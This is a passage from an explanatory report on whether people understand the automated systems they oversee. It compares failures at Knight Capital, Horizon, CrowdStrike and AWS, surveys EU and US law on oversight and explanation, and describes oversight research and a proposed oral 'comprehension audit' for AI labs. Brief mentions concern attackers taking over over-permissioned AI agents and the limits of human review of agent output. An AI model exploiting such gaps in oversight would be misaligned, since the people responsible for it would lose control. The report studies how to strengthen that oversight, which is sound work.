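A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the program handles 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. If 30,000 requests are waiting, those at the back would wait half an hour, so they expire before their turn. Each expired request produces a new one, so the queue doesn't shrink and the program spends most of its time on requests that are no longer valid. It can recover only if somebody clears the queue or limits new requests.

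AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several measures, carefully, to avoid causing further damage. At 4.14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the machines running the program, which cleared the queues. Every server had a lease again by 5.28, three hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

In a further failure, automation acted on false information. New virtual machines started before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks sometimes reported healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. AWS's monitoring detected this at 6.52, and at 9.36 engineers switched off the automatic removal of equipment. To do that safely, they had to know that the checks were wrong and the equipment was healthy.

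Legitimate customers also lost access to AWS's support centre for almost three hours. AWS had designed the centre to bypass its account information system if that system failed to respond, but had not planned for invalid responses, which locked the customers out.

Better understanding could more plausibly have shortened the recovery than prevented the original fault, which it could have prevented only if someone had thought of that particular sequence. If the engineers had practised restarting the lease program after a long outage, they might have avoided much of the delay between 2.25 and 4.14. Bainbridge had warned about such a lack of practice. AWS now plans to test that recovery regularly.

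### Which causes mattered most

Excessive authority explains more of Knight's loss than missing understanding does. If every engineer at Knight had known the history of Power Peg, the technician might still have missed the eighth server, but the team would probably not have spread the fault to the other seven. Knight would have lost very little if the $2 million limit had been able to stop orders, even with a team that had never heard of Power Peg.

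At CrowdStrike, poor testing let the fault through, and the company's ability to change millions of computers at once spread it worldwide. At AWS, an untested sequence of events started the outage, and the lack of a practised recovery prolonged it. Secrecy was the main problem only in the Horizon case, where the software's errors could have remained an accounting nuisance if the people who knew about them had told the investigators and the courts.

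Understanding seems to have mattered more for recovery than for prevention. Simple checks and automatic limits could have stopped the failures at Knight and CrowdStrike before they did much damage, and they act faster than people can. Once something unexpected had happened, the outcome depended on what people knew. Knight's team made the failure worse because they lacked two facts about their own router. AWS's engineers were able to rescue a system that its automation could not repair.

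The checks also depended on earlier understanding, because somebody has to know what a system could do wrong before deciding what to limit or test. More than a year before the router failed, Knight's reviewers had a chance to ask what it could do if it was faulty. To ask this, they needed to know the system's purpose and limits, but they needed only a general idea of its code.

None of the four cases shows that automation eroded anyone's skills. Knight's knowledge of Power Peg may have faded over nine years, as Naur would expect of code whose programmers have moved on. But the SEC did not investigate whether anyone at Knight still remembered it, and Knight may just never have written down that the old code was still there.

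### What failure reports leave out

Failure reports are a biased sample of how automation performs. AWS's software maintains hundreds of thousands of directory entries for services such as DynamoDB, and nobody publishes a report when an update works. The public list of AWS post-event summaries has seven entries from August 2019 to October 2025, about one a year. A reader can't tell from those seven events alone how often the automation fails, or whether people doing the same work by hand would make fewer mistakes.

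Mistakes by people leave even fewer traces when they are small. In 2011, Knight lost $7.5 million because staff forgot to remove test data. That loss appears in the SEC's order only as background to one sixty times as large. Many firms must have had similar accidents that no regulator described.

The bias can also mislead readers about how well staff understand their systems. Suppose a company has 100 faults in a year, and an experienced engineer recognises and fixes 90 of them within minutes. The other ten become outages, and the company publishes a report on the worst one. Someone who reads only that report will conclude that the staff did not understand their systems, although they understood 90 of the 100 faults. But a company whose staff understand very little may have nothing to report because it has been lucky so far.

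Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The 97 e-mails at Knight seem impossible to miss now that we know what they meant. Judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar messages they received on days when nothing went wrong. The SOC analysts who learn to dismiss a whole class of alerts also have difficulty telling real warnings from routine messages.

The reports also come from organizations with different interests. CrowdStrike and AWS wrote their own and had customers to reassure. Both explained the technical failures precisely, but neither discussed whether its engineers were overworked or had lost experienced colleagues. The report on Knight came from a settlement the company negotiated with its regulator. The Post Office inquiry is independent and took evidence in public, which may be why it reveals the most about who knew what.

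All four failures came from software that followed fixed instructions. CrowdStrike could identify the exact value its program tried to read, and AWS could work out the order in which its two programs acted. Investigators may find it harder to trace damage caused by an AI agent, because they can't rely on the agent's written reasons. The time Knight, CrowdStrike and AWS took to diagnose their failures could therefore be a poor guide to how long a company would need to explain an agent's mistake.

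### The four cases compared

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Horizon, from 1999 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | AWS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the automation did** | Kept trading after customers' orders were complete | Showed shortfalls that did not exist | Crashed customers' computers after an update | Emptied the directory entry of a service that others relied on |
| **Who understood it** | Staff missed the old code and its shared flag | Some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew of errors | Nobody at CrowdStrike noticed the mismatch, and customers could not inspect the file | Engineers knew the system but had not foreseen the sequence |
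| **How long diagnosis took** | About 45 minutes to stop the orders | Known to some before launch, but about 20 years from the first false prosecutions to the first quashed convictions | 78 minutes to withdraw the update | 50 minutes for the first fault, and nearly two hours to find a way out of the second |
| **Main causes** | Excessive authority, no check of the installation, forgotten code | Secrecy | Poor testing, release to everyone at once | Untested timing, no practised recovery |
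| **Would better understanding have helped?** | Yes, it would probably have prevented the harmful attempt at a fix | Only if those who had it had shared it | Little for customers, who needed control over the timing | Probably, by shortening the recovery |

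## What the law requires people to understand

Knight Capital paid $12 million for breaking a rule on trading controls, and the charge did not depend on whether its staff understood their router. Other laws do address understanding, whether by the staff who oversee a system, the people its decisions affect, or the institution that relies on it.

### Staff who oversee the software

The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has applied to investment firms since January 2018. It requires a firm's compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading algorithms operate and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. The firm must also employ enough people who know the algorithms, the trading strategies behind them, and how to monitor and test them. It must regularly evaluate these people's skills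 and keep them up to date.

The standard requires technical controls as well as understanding. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds, automatic limits must block oversized orders, and a "kill functionality" must let the firm immediately cancel any orders that have not yet traded. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If its loss had grown steadily, an alert after five seconds would have come before the loss reached $1 million. But cancelling orders would not have reversed the trades already made, and someone would still have had to work out how to stop the router from sending more orders.

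The EU AI Act covers a wider range of software. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or filters job applications. Three of its articles concern the people in charge:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".
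- Article 14 requires developers to enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

These duties require a loan officer to understand the system's purpose and limits and, to some extent, the reason for a decision, but not how the model works inside. They also don't specify what she must be competent in. A bank might take "competence" to mean skill with the software and appoint someone who has never assessed a borrower without it. That person could know from the manual that the model is unreliable for seasonal workers and still be unable to judge a fruit picker's bank statements.

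None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The Act also largely exempts private companies' systems already in use when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. A bank that introduces a credit model in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14.

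The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, but only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to "interpret and use" the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

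If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the software falls outside the rules. Otherwise, the business must tell people about the software, explain its decisions on request and in many cases let them opt out. Businesses don't have to employ a reviewer who understands the output, but they avoid these duties if they do. This gives them a reason to train reviewers, but also to exaggerate what their reviewers know. How much a reviewer must understand depends on what "interpret" means. A recruiter who knows only that 80 is a better score than 60 can use the output, but he can't tell whether an applicant's 60 reflects poor qualifications or an employment gap that she explained in her letter.

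The rules may affect hiring more than bank lending, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial-privacy law already covers.

### People who want to know why

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, protects the people affected by automated decisions. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people can usually put their own case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

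These rights were hard to apply when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it withheld the weights of the factors, saying they were a trade secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

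In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have a right to an explanation only from the lender, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA does know, but wouldn't have to explain them to her because it hadn't made the decision.

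The ruling doesn't define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A lender whose officers approve a quarter of applicants with poor scores would be harder to classify.

In a second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in February 2025, the court addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the customer might not understand them. An explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

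This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The woman the invented bank refused could now argue that she is entitled to an explanation like "with fourteen months in your job, we would have offered you the loan". The court gave this as only one acceptable form, so the bank could choose another. But the words "actually applied" arguably rule out an explanation that comes from a simpler imitation of the model and gives a reason the model didn't use.

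The court also restricted the trade-secret defence. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A national law can't create a general exemption for trade secrets.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It is broader than Article 22 because it covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even if a person took part, though it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. People may have to wait until December 2027 to use this right. The postponement seems not to cover the chapter that contains Article 86, but it does cover the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

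American law has required lenders to give reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses, she is entitled to a statement of reasons, which must be "specific" and "indicate the principal reason(s)". The lender can't just tell her that her score was too low.

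This duty applies whether software, a person or both made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. It also affects the choice of model, because a lender can't truthfully complete the notice if it can't find out why an application was rejected.

The applicant may still learn little from the American notice. According to the regulator's official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The invented bank could therefore write "time in job" and "debt relative to income". The applicant could correct a wrong entry, but she wouldn't learn that six more months in her job would have got her the loan. The European right can give her more to act on, but she doesn't have to ask for the American notice.

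### Banks that rely on models

From 2011, American bank supervisors judged banks' use of models against guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

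Part of the guidance covers conceptual soundness, which is whether a model's design suits its purpose. Reviewers assess and document the main design choices, assumptions, expert judgements and data. When examining a model's theory isn't practical, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead. A bank could therefore compare an opaque credit model with the four-line points card even if no one can read the opaque one. Rudin wanted lenders to publish this comparison, but the guidance doesn't recommend publishing it or preferring the readable model if the two perform equally well.

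Another part concerns "effective challenge", which the guidance defines as "critical analysis conducted by objective experts". These experts need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get it changed. At the invented bank, a reviewer might find that the developers had fitted the model to people with permanent jobs. Her finding would not help seasonal workers if the head of lending could ignore it. Similarly, some Post Office employees knew about Horizon's errors, but the prosecutions continued.

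The guidance also covers models that a bank buys from suppliers, who may withhold code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand such a model, including its design and the data behind it. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, they should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

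However, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, concluded that SR 11-7 had in effect been a rule, although the agencies called it guidance.

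The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, because they don't count as models. Although this is the guidance that deals most directly with checking models, it excludes generative AI and AI agents, whose reasons are the hardest to check, as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should still decide on suitable controls for them.

The agencies planned to begin filling this gap by asking banks and others for information. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, said a request for information on banks' use of AI would come "in the near future". In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. The request had probably not appeared by mid-November, since the law firm Steptoe left it out of a review of recent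 regulatory developments. The FDIC has published a separate request, but it concerns the agency's examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for them, which is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. It recommends matching controls to the consequences of a failure. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

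Under the OCC's framework, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or stop what the system does, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Capacity matters because even an expert with full authority can't evaluate 500 refusals in a shift. The framework also rates systems on explainability, which Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as credit-refusal notices.

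The OCC's supervisory framework for AI creates no duties of its own. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) stresses that the OCC doesn't even expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

### Security software mostly falls outside the AI Act's strictest duties

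An agent that isolates the accounts laptop would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. A playbook that follows only rules written by people is unlikely to count as AI, because the Act's introductory text excludes such systems. An agent built on a language model counts as AI, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include defending a network.

The nearest entry on that list covers "safety components" in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies and essential digital services. Under the introductory text, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. An electricity company's SOC could therefore let an agent disconnect computers without meeting Article 14, even if disconnecting the wrong one interrupted the supply. Because of the word "solely", the agent might be high-risk if it also controlled equipment that prevents fires or explosions.

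The Act's high-risk list includes software that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, so the Act may well also cover a security tool that scores staff on how likely they are to steal data. Automatically suspending a courier's account for suspected fraud might trigger Article 22 of the GDPR because he would lose his income, but isolating a clerk's laptop for ten minutes would rarely affect her enough to do so.

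Other EU laws require directors to understand cyber risk in general. Under the NIS2 Directive, directors of organisations in important sectors must take training so that they can identify risks and assess how the organisation manages them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires directors to maintain enough knowledge to "understand and assess" technology risk. These duties are useful because directors decide how much authority software has. But a director can take a course on cyber risk without learning that her company's agent closes alerts overnight, and neither law requires the analyst on shift to be able to question the agent.

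American bank supervisors have begun to ask more specific questions about AI agents. They want to know whether banks use agents to identify and respond to threats, who approves the agents' actions, and how the bank can shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. The OCC's framework also covers the danger of an attacker taking over an agent that has too many permissions or too little supervision, according to The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). So far, supervisors are gathering information and have not prescribed how banks should address these issues.

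### A person who only clicks "approve"

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies could try to avoid it by adding a person to the process. The invented bank could have an officer click "approve" on every refusal and then claim that a person had decided.

European data-protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, as revised in 2018, require human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was more than symbolic.

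A token reviewer should therefore not protect a company from Article 22, and the SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to use one as a defense. If a lender relies heavily on a bureau's score, the bureau's calculation can be an automated decision even if an employee at the lender signs the letter. It is less certain that this reasoning applies when a bank calculates the score itself and its own officer signs.

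The harder problem is proving how closely an officer reviewed a case. An applicant who gets a letter with an officer's name on it can't tell whether the officer studied her file for twenty minutes or five seconds. Records can help a court or regulator find out. For example, an officer who signed 480 refusals in an eight-hour shift spent at most a minute on each, on average.

A conscientious officer may read each file, have full authority to change the result, and still accept most of the model's mistakes, as many participants in the experiments did. The GDPR would probably treat her involvement as meaningful, so a company could lawfully avoid Article 22 with a reviewer who adds little protection. The applicant would then lose the right to contest the decision under that article. The AI Act's right to an explanation would partly help the applicant, because it applies whether or not a human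 is involved.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make automated decisions easier to justify. A company could automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could make it instead. If this became law, companies would have less need for token reviewers, but people would have fewer grounds for objecting to the automation.

### Few of these rules test what anyone knows

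A law can require people to understand automated decisions without providing any way to check whether they do. The table shows what a regulator or court could examine under each rule.

| Rule | Who must understand what | Evidence to examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU trading standard | Staff: the firm's algorithms, in more or less detail depending on their role | The firm's own evaluations of staff skills |
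| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Overseers: the system's limits and output | Instructions, design documents and training records |
| California's rules | Reviewers: how to interpret and use the output | What reviewers knew, read and could change |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Affected people: how the company used their data | The explanation the company gave |
| US credit-refusal rule | Applicants: the main reasons for refusal | The notice, compared with the factors the lender used |
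| SR 26-2 | Banks: a model's design and limitations | Validation reports, though the guidance is not enforceable |

The trading standard comes closest to requiring a test, because a firm must regularly evaluate its staff's skills. But the firm chooses the questions and the pass mark. A compliance officer could pass by describing how an algorithm normally works, without knowing what it would do if a flag on its orders changed meaning, which is the kind of question that mattered at Knight.

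Under the AI Act, a bank would most easily prove competence with certificates and attendance records. These show that an officer took a course, but not that she can recognise a wrong score today. Because Article 26 requires competence as well as training, a regulator could test her by giving her ten old applications and asking which scores she would question. The Act doesn't require anyone to run such a test before an accident or a complaint.

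The rules for affected people mostly set standards for the explanation. A court can decide whether a bank's statement is accurate and clear without asking whether the applicant understood it. That seems reasonable, since a bank controls what it writes but can't make an applicant read it. An employer has much more control over what its staff know, so this is a weaker reason for not testing overseers' understanding.

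The law can require people to be tested directly, as it does in aviation. EU rules require airline pilots to pass a proficiency check with their operator every six months, usually in a simulator where instructors can stage engine failures and other emergencies. No comparable check exists for the loan officers and SOC analysts whom organisations count as human oversight.

### The case against stricter rules

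Opponents of further regulation can point out that much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on how many decisions a firm makes. If documenting and validating a credit model costs 200,000 a year, a bank that makes 200,000 loans a year pays 1 per loan, while one that makes 2,000 pays 100. That is a sixth of the 600 that the invented bank earns when a borrower repays. Small banks might then stop lending to unusual borrowers, or all buy a standard model from the same supplier, which would spread that supplier's mistakes across many banks. Limiting the American guidance mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets avoids some of this cost but leaves customers of smaller banks with less protection.

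Rules designed for something else can also prevent useful automation. The American Banker article supports excluding language models from the April guidance because applying the old framework rigidly had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. But it criticises the agencies for removing the framework without replacing it. The OCC's later framework partly answers that criticism, but only for examiners of the banks the OCC supervises.

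Trade secrets justify limiting who sees a model more than they justify letting nobody examine it. A full description of a credit model could help a competitor copy it or help a fraudster design applications that pass. One applicant's counterfactual reveals little, but a fraudster who sent in thousands of applications could learn much more. Security rules are more sensitive, because an intruder who learns which behaviour triggers isolation can avoid that behaviour. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling offers a workable compromise, in which a regulator or judge sees the disputed material and decides how much the customer needs. The same approach would let a regulator inspect a SOC's detection rules without publishing them.

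Slower defence is a strong objection to requiring a person to approve every response, because the fastest intruders spread before an analyst could decide. But Article 14 doesn't generally require approval of each decision, and a person who monitors the system and can stop it may be enough. Requiring analysts to show once a year that they can investigate alerts unaided would not delay any response. A two-day test would take about 1 per cent of each analyst's working year.

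A more basic objection is that firms have their own reasons to understand their systems, so the law could simply make them pay for the damage they cause. Liability works best where the firm notices the harm and bears most of it, as Knight did. It works badly where the harm falls on people who can't easily prove what went wrong, such as the subpostmasters, or borrowers who are refused by a faulty model and may not know there was a mistake to sue over. The case for a legal duty to understand is therefore stronger for lending and hiring than for a company's defence of its own laptops, unless the company's customers would also suffer if that defence failed.

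## How to build understanding into oversight

Laws that require competent overseers rarely include a way to check that they are competent. An organisation can do this itself by writing a specification for each automated decision. The specification should list who must understand the decision, what they must understand and how deeply, how they will show that they understand it, and what the software may no longer do if they can't.

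### What an overseer needs besides knowledge

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight as a way of reducing risk. They argue that it works only if the person doing it meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or undo its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
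- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or distracted person may not manage.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk and has no strong interest in looking away.

Suppose an analyst knows that the agent has isolated the wrong laptop, but only a manager who starts work at nine can release it. The analyst has epistemic access but no causal power. A colleague whose bonus depends on the number of tickets he closes may lack fitting intentions. Teaching either of them how language models work would not help. Lin and colleagues' Cognitive Integrity Threshold covers only epistemic access, so a person can be well above the threshold and still be an ineffective safeguard.

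The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a particular job requires. They also point out that the same measure can both help and harm oversight. Holding overseers accountable may make them more attentive, but if they have to file a report whenever they overrule the software, some will accept outputs they doubt. A bank could avoid this by asking its loan officers for a one-line reason for every decision, whether they accept the model's output or overrule it.

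*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions and divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a loan officer corrects one refusal. In systemic oversight, a developer studies months of decisions and refits the model. In compliance oversight, someone with the power to order changes checks that the bank is meeting its legal duties. An officer who sees the model misjudge one fruit picker can't tell whether it misjudges all of them, but the developer can. The bank therefore has to name someone for each layer and decide how the officer's doubts will reach the developer.

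Within each layer, Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and then whether they can act and have a suitable action available. These questions help locate a weakness. At Knight, for example, the warning e-mails were available but staff didn't notice them.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form that organisations can fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the form showed that two officially appointed overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The trials showed that the form helps people plan, but did not measure whether overseers then catch more mistakes.

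### Keeping reviewers able to review

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard in its field. Even the most carefully designed checkpoint system it found had not been tested for whether analysts catch the agent's errors at the checkpoints. Mitchell and colleagues list many measures that could help, largely as proposals, and the evidence for most of them is indirect.

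A reviewer can record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think first helped them catch more bad advice. But *Who Goes First?* (2022) cites a study in which people who had to record a provisional prediction became only marginally more accurate, and *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes another that found no significant difference in accuracy. In the second study, people who judged first were 65 per cent more likely to revise their answers, which suggests they don't simply stick to their first opinion, though their revised answers may still be wrong.

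If an analyst needs 30 minutes to investigate an alert and 5 to check the agent's draft, investigating every alert before reading the draft would cancel the time the agent saves. Doing this for a random tenth of alerts would add an average of 3 minutes per alert and give the SOC a continuous record of how well its analysts judge alerts unaided.

Managers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Many airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. Rarity matters because people miss more targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when half do, according to *Using Eye Movements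 to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted items help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. When the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback, the students found more of the real Ts and took about 8 per cent longer to decide that a display had none. In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test displays.

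If a SOC plants only false claims of malware, its analysts may get better at spotting those and nothing else. Reading an agent's report is also different from looking for a letter, so the benefit may not carry over. Planting as many tests as Becker and colleagues did would give analysts a fifth more cases to review. Analysts might also dismiss a real attack as a test, or respond to a test by disconnecting a working machine. To prevent the second mistake, the software should reveal the test as soon as the analyst commits to a verdict, before the verdict takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues add that planting tests is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results in pay reviews, staff will learn to pass the tests, which may not make them better at reviewing.

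Rotation and breaks address the limits of attention that Bainbridge described and that studies cited in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* also found. These limits are a reason to change tasks during a shift, but they don't establish how often to do so. Handovers also take time. If a new analyst needs 15 minutes to catch up, changing over every two hours takes an eighth of the working day. Less time is lost if the same analyst alternates between supervising the agent and investigating alerts herself, and finishes any investigation she has started before switching.

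Regular work without the machine is meant to preserve skill. Research on *adaptive automation* in cars follows a related idea, in which the software hands control back to a driver who has stopped paying attention. That keeps the driver engaged for the moment, but doesn't prove that drivers keep their skill over the years. The studies of accountants, pilots and doctors did not measure how much practice would have prevented a loss of skill, so an employer has to choose an amount of practice and check whether it is enough.

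The pilots in Casner's study could still fly by hand but had trouble diagnosing faults, which suggests that routine alerts would give analysts poor practice. A SOC could give analysts a few difficult cases from its archive each month, along with some ordinary live alerts. The agent can work on the live alerts in the background and hide its answers until the analyst has finished, so the SOC stays protected. The main drawback is that analysts spend time the agent would have saved.

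In recovery drills, staff practise switching the automation off, finding out what it has done and restoring normal service. The case for them rests on failures such as those at Knight and AWS, where engineers had to improvise, and on practice in other industries, such as airline pilots' six-monthly checks. A drill on live systems can cause the outage it is meant to rehearse. Staff can use a copy instead, but it may lack the forgotten code or faulty setting that would cause trouble in the real system.

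Limiting how many decisions reviewers must check gives them the time that every other measure needs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline marks and on the kinds of answer where they knew the AI was weak. The workshops collected opinions and did not count missed errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured pathology experts' assessments and found that they shifted towards an AI's suggestion, and appeared to shift further under time pressure.

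An organisation can calculate how many decisions its staff can review by multiplying the number of reviewers by the minutes each has available, then dividing by the minutes one review takes. Three analysts with four hours each and ten minutes per review can handle 72 decisions in a shift. If the agent makes 200, the SOC can hire more people, make the agent wait, or admit that people check only a sample. Staff should review urgent steps, such as isolating a laptop, after the agent has taken them.

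### An oral examination for people who approve AI's work

Bodkin and colleagues designed the comprehension audit for companies that build the most advanced AI models, where AI now writes most new code. The auditors examine the people responsible for a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. Those people are accountable for all of it, however much of the work AI did. The audit has five main steps:

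1. **Selection.** Auditors with expert knowledge follow the company's work for months. They pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as the falling rate of review comments that Bodkin and colleagues found in public code.
2. **Short notice.** The auditors study the contribution without telling the people responsible. Contributors hear about the audit only when the auditors schedule a meeting, which is soon enough that they can't learn everything they should already have known.
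3. **Oral examination.** For up to about ninety minutes, contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say if an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work.
4. **Grading.** The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure.
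5. **Response.** After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that staff have closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its right to release work and must withdraw affected releases.

Contributors can appeal to a review board, but any halt stays in force during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does, so a team can't avoid a failure by being too busy to attend.

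The auditors expect different depths of understanding for different parts of the work:

| Depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, what the software does, and how the team reached its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and how the team analysed the results |
| Limited understanding | The inside of the AI model, where nobody has to explain more than experts in the field generally can |

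A team passes if at least one member can answer adequately on each important point. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert on an important system leaves, those who continue the work should have two months to rebuild the missing knowledge.

They illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built a program that scores test runs of a model and automatically promotes the best version. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader says the program would exclude it. In fact, the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has already happened. The team fails, even though the software had passed its automatic tests and colleagues had reviewed every change.

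In the other case, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result and reports only the second run. He can list three possible causes but doesn't know which is right, and he can't justify leaving out the first run. He still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because he understands what he did and what he left unresolved. Bodkin and colleagues want a failure to mean only that understanding was lost, partly so that people have no reason to hide their mistakes.

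Nobody has yet piloted these audits. In the proposed pilot, two full-time auditors would carry out about 22 audits in three months. This would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of the company's, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to prepare better if they know they may be audited. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

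### How many audits to hold

Suppose that a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution then passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independently chosen ones all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance *p* of finding at least one failure is therefore:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Rearranging gives (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 1 − *p*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of audits:

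*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

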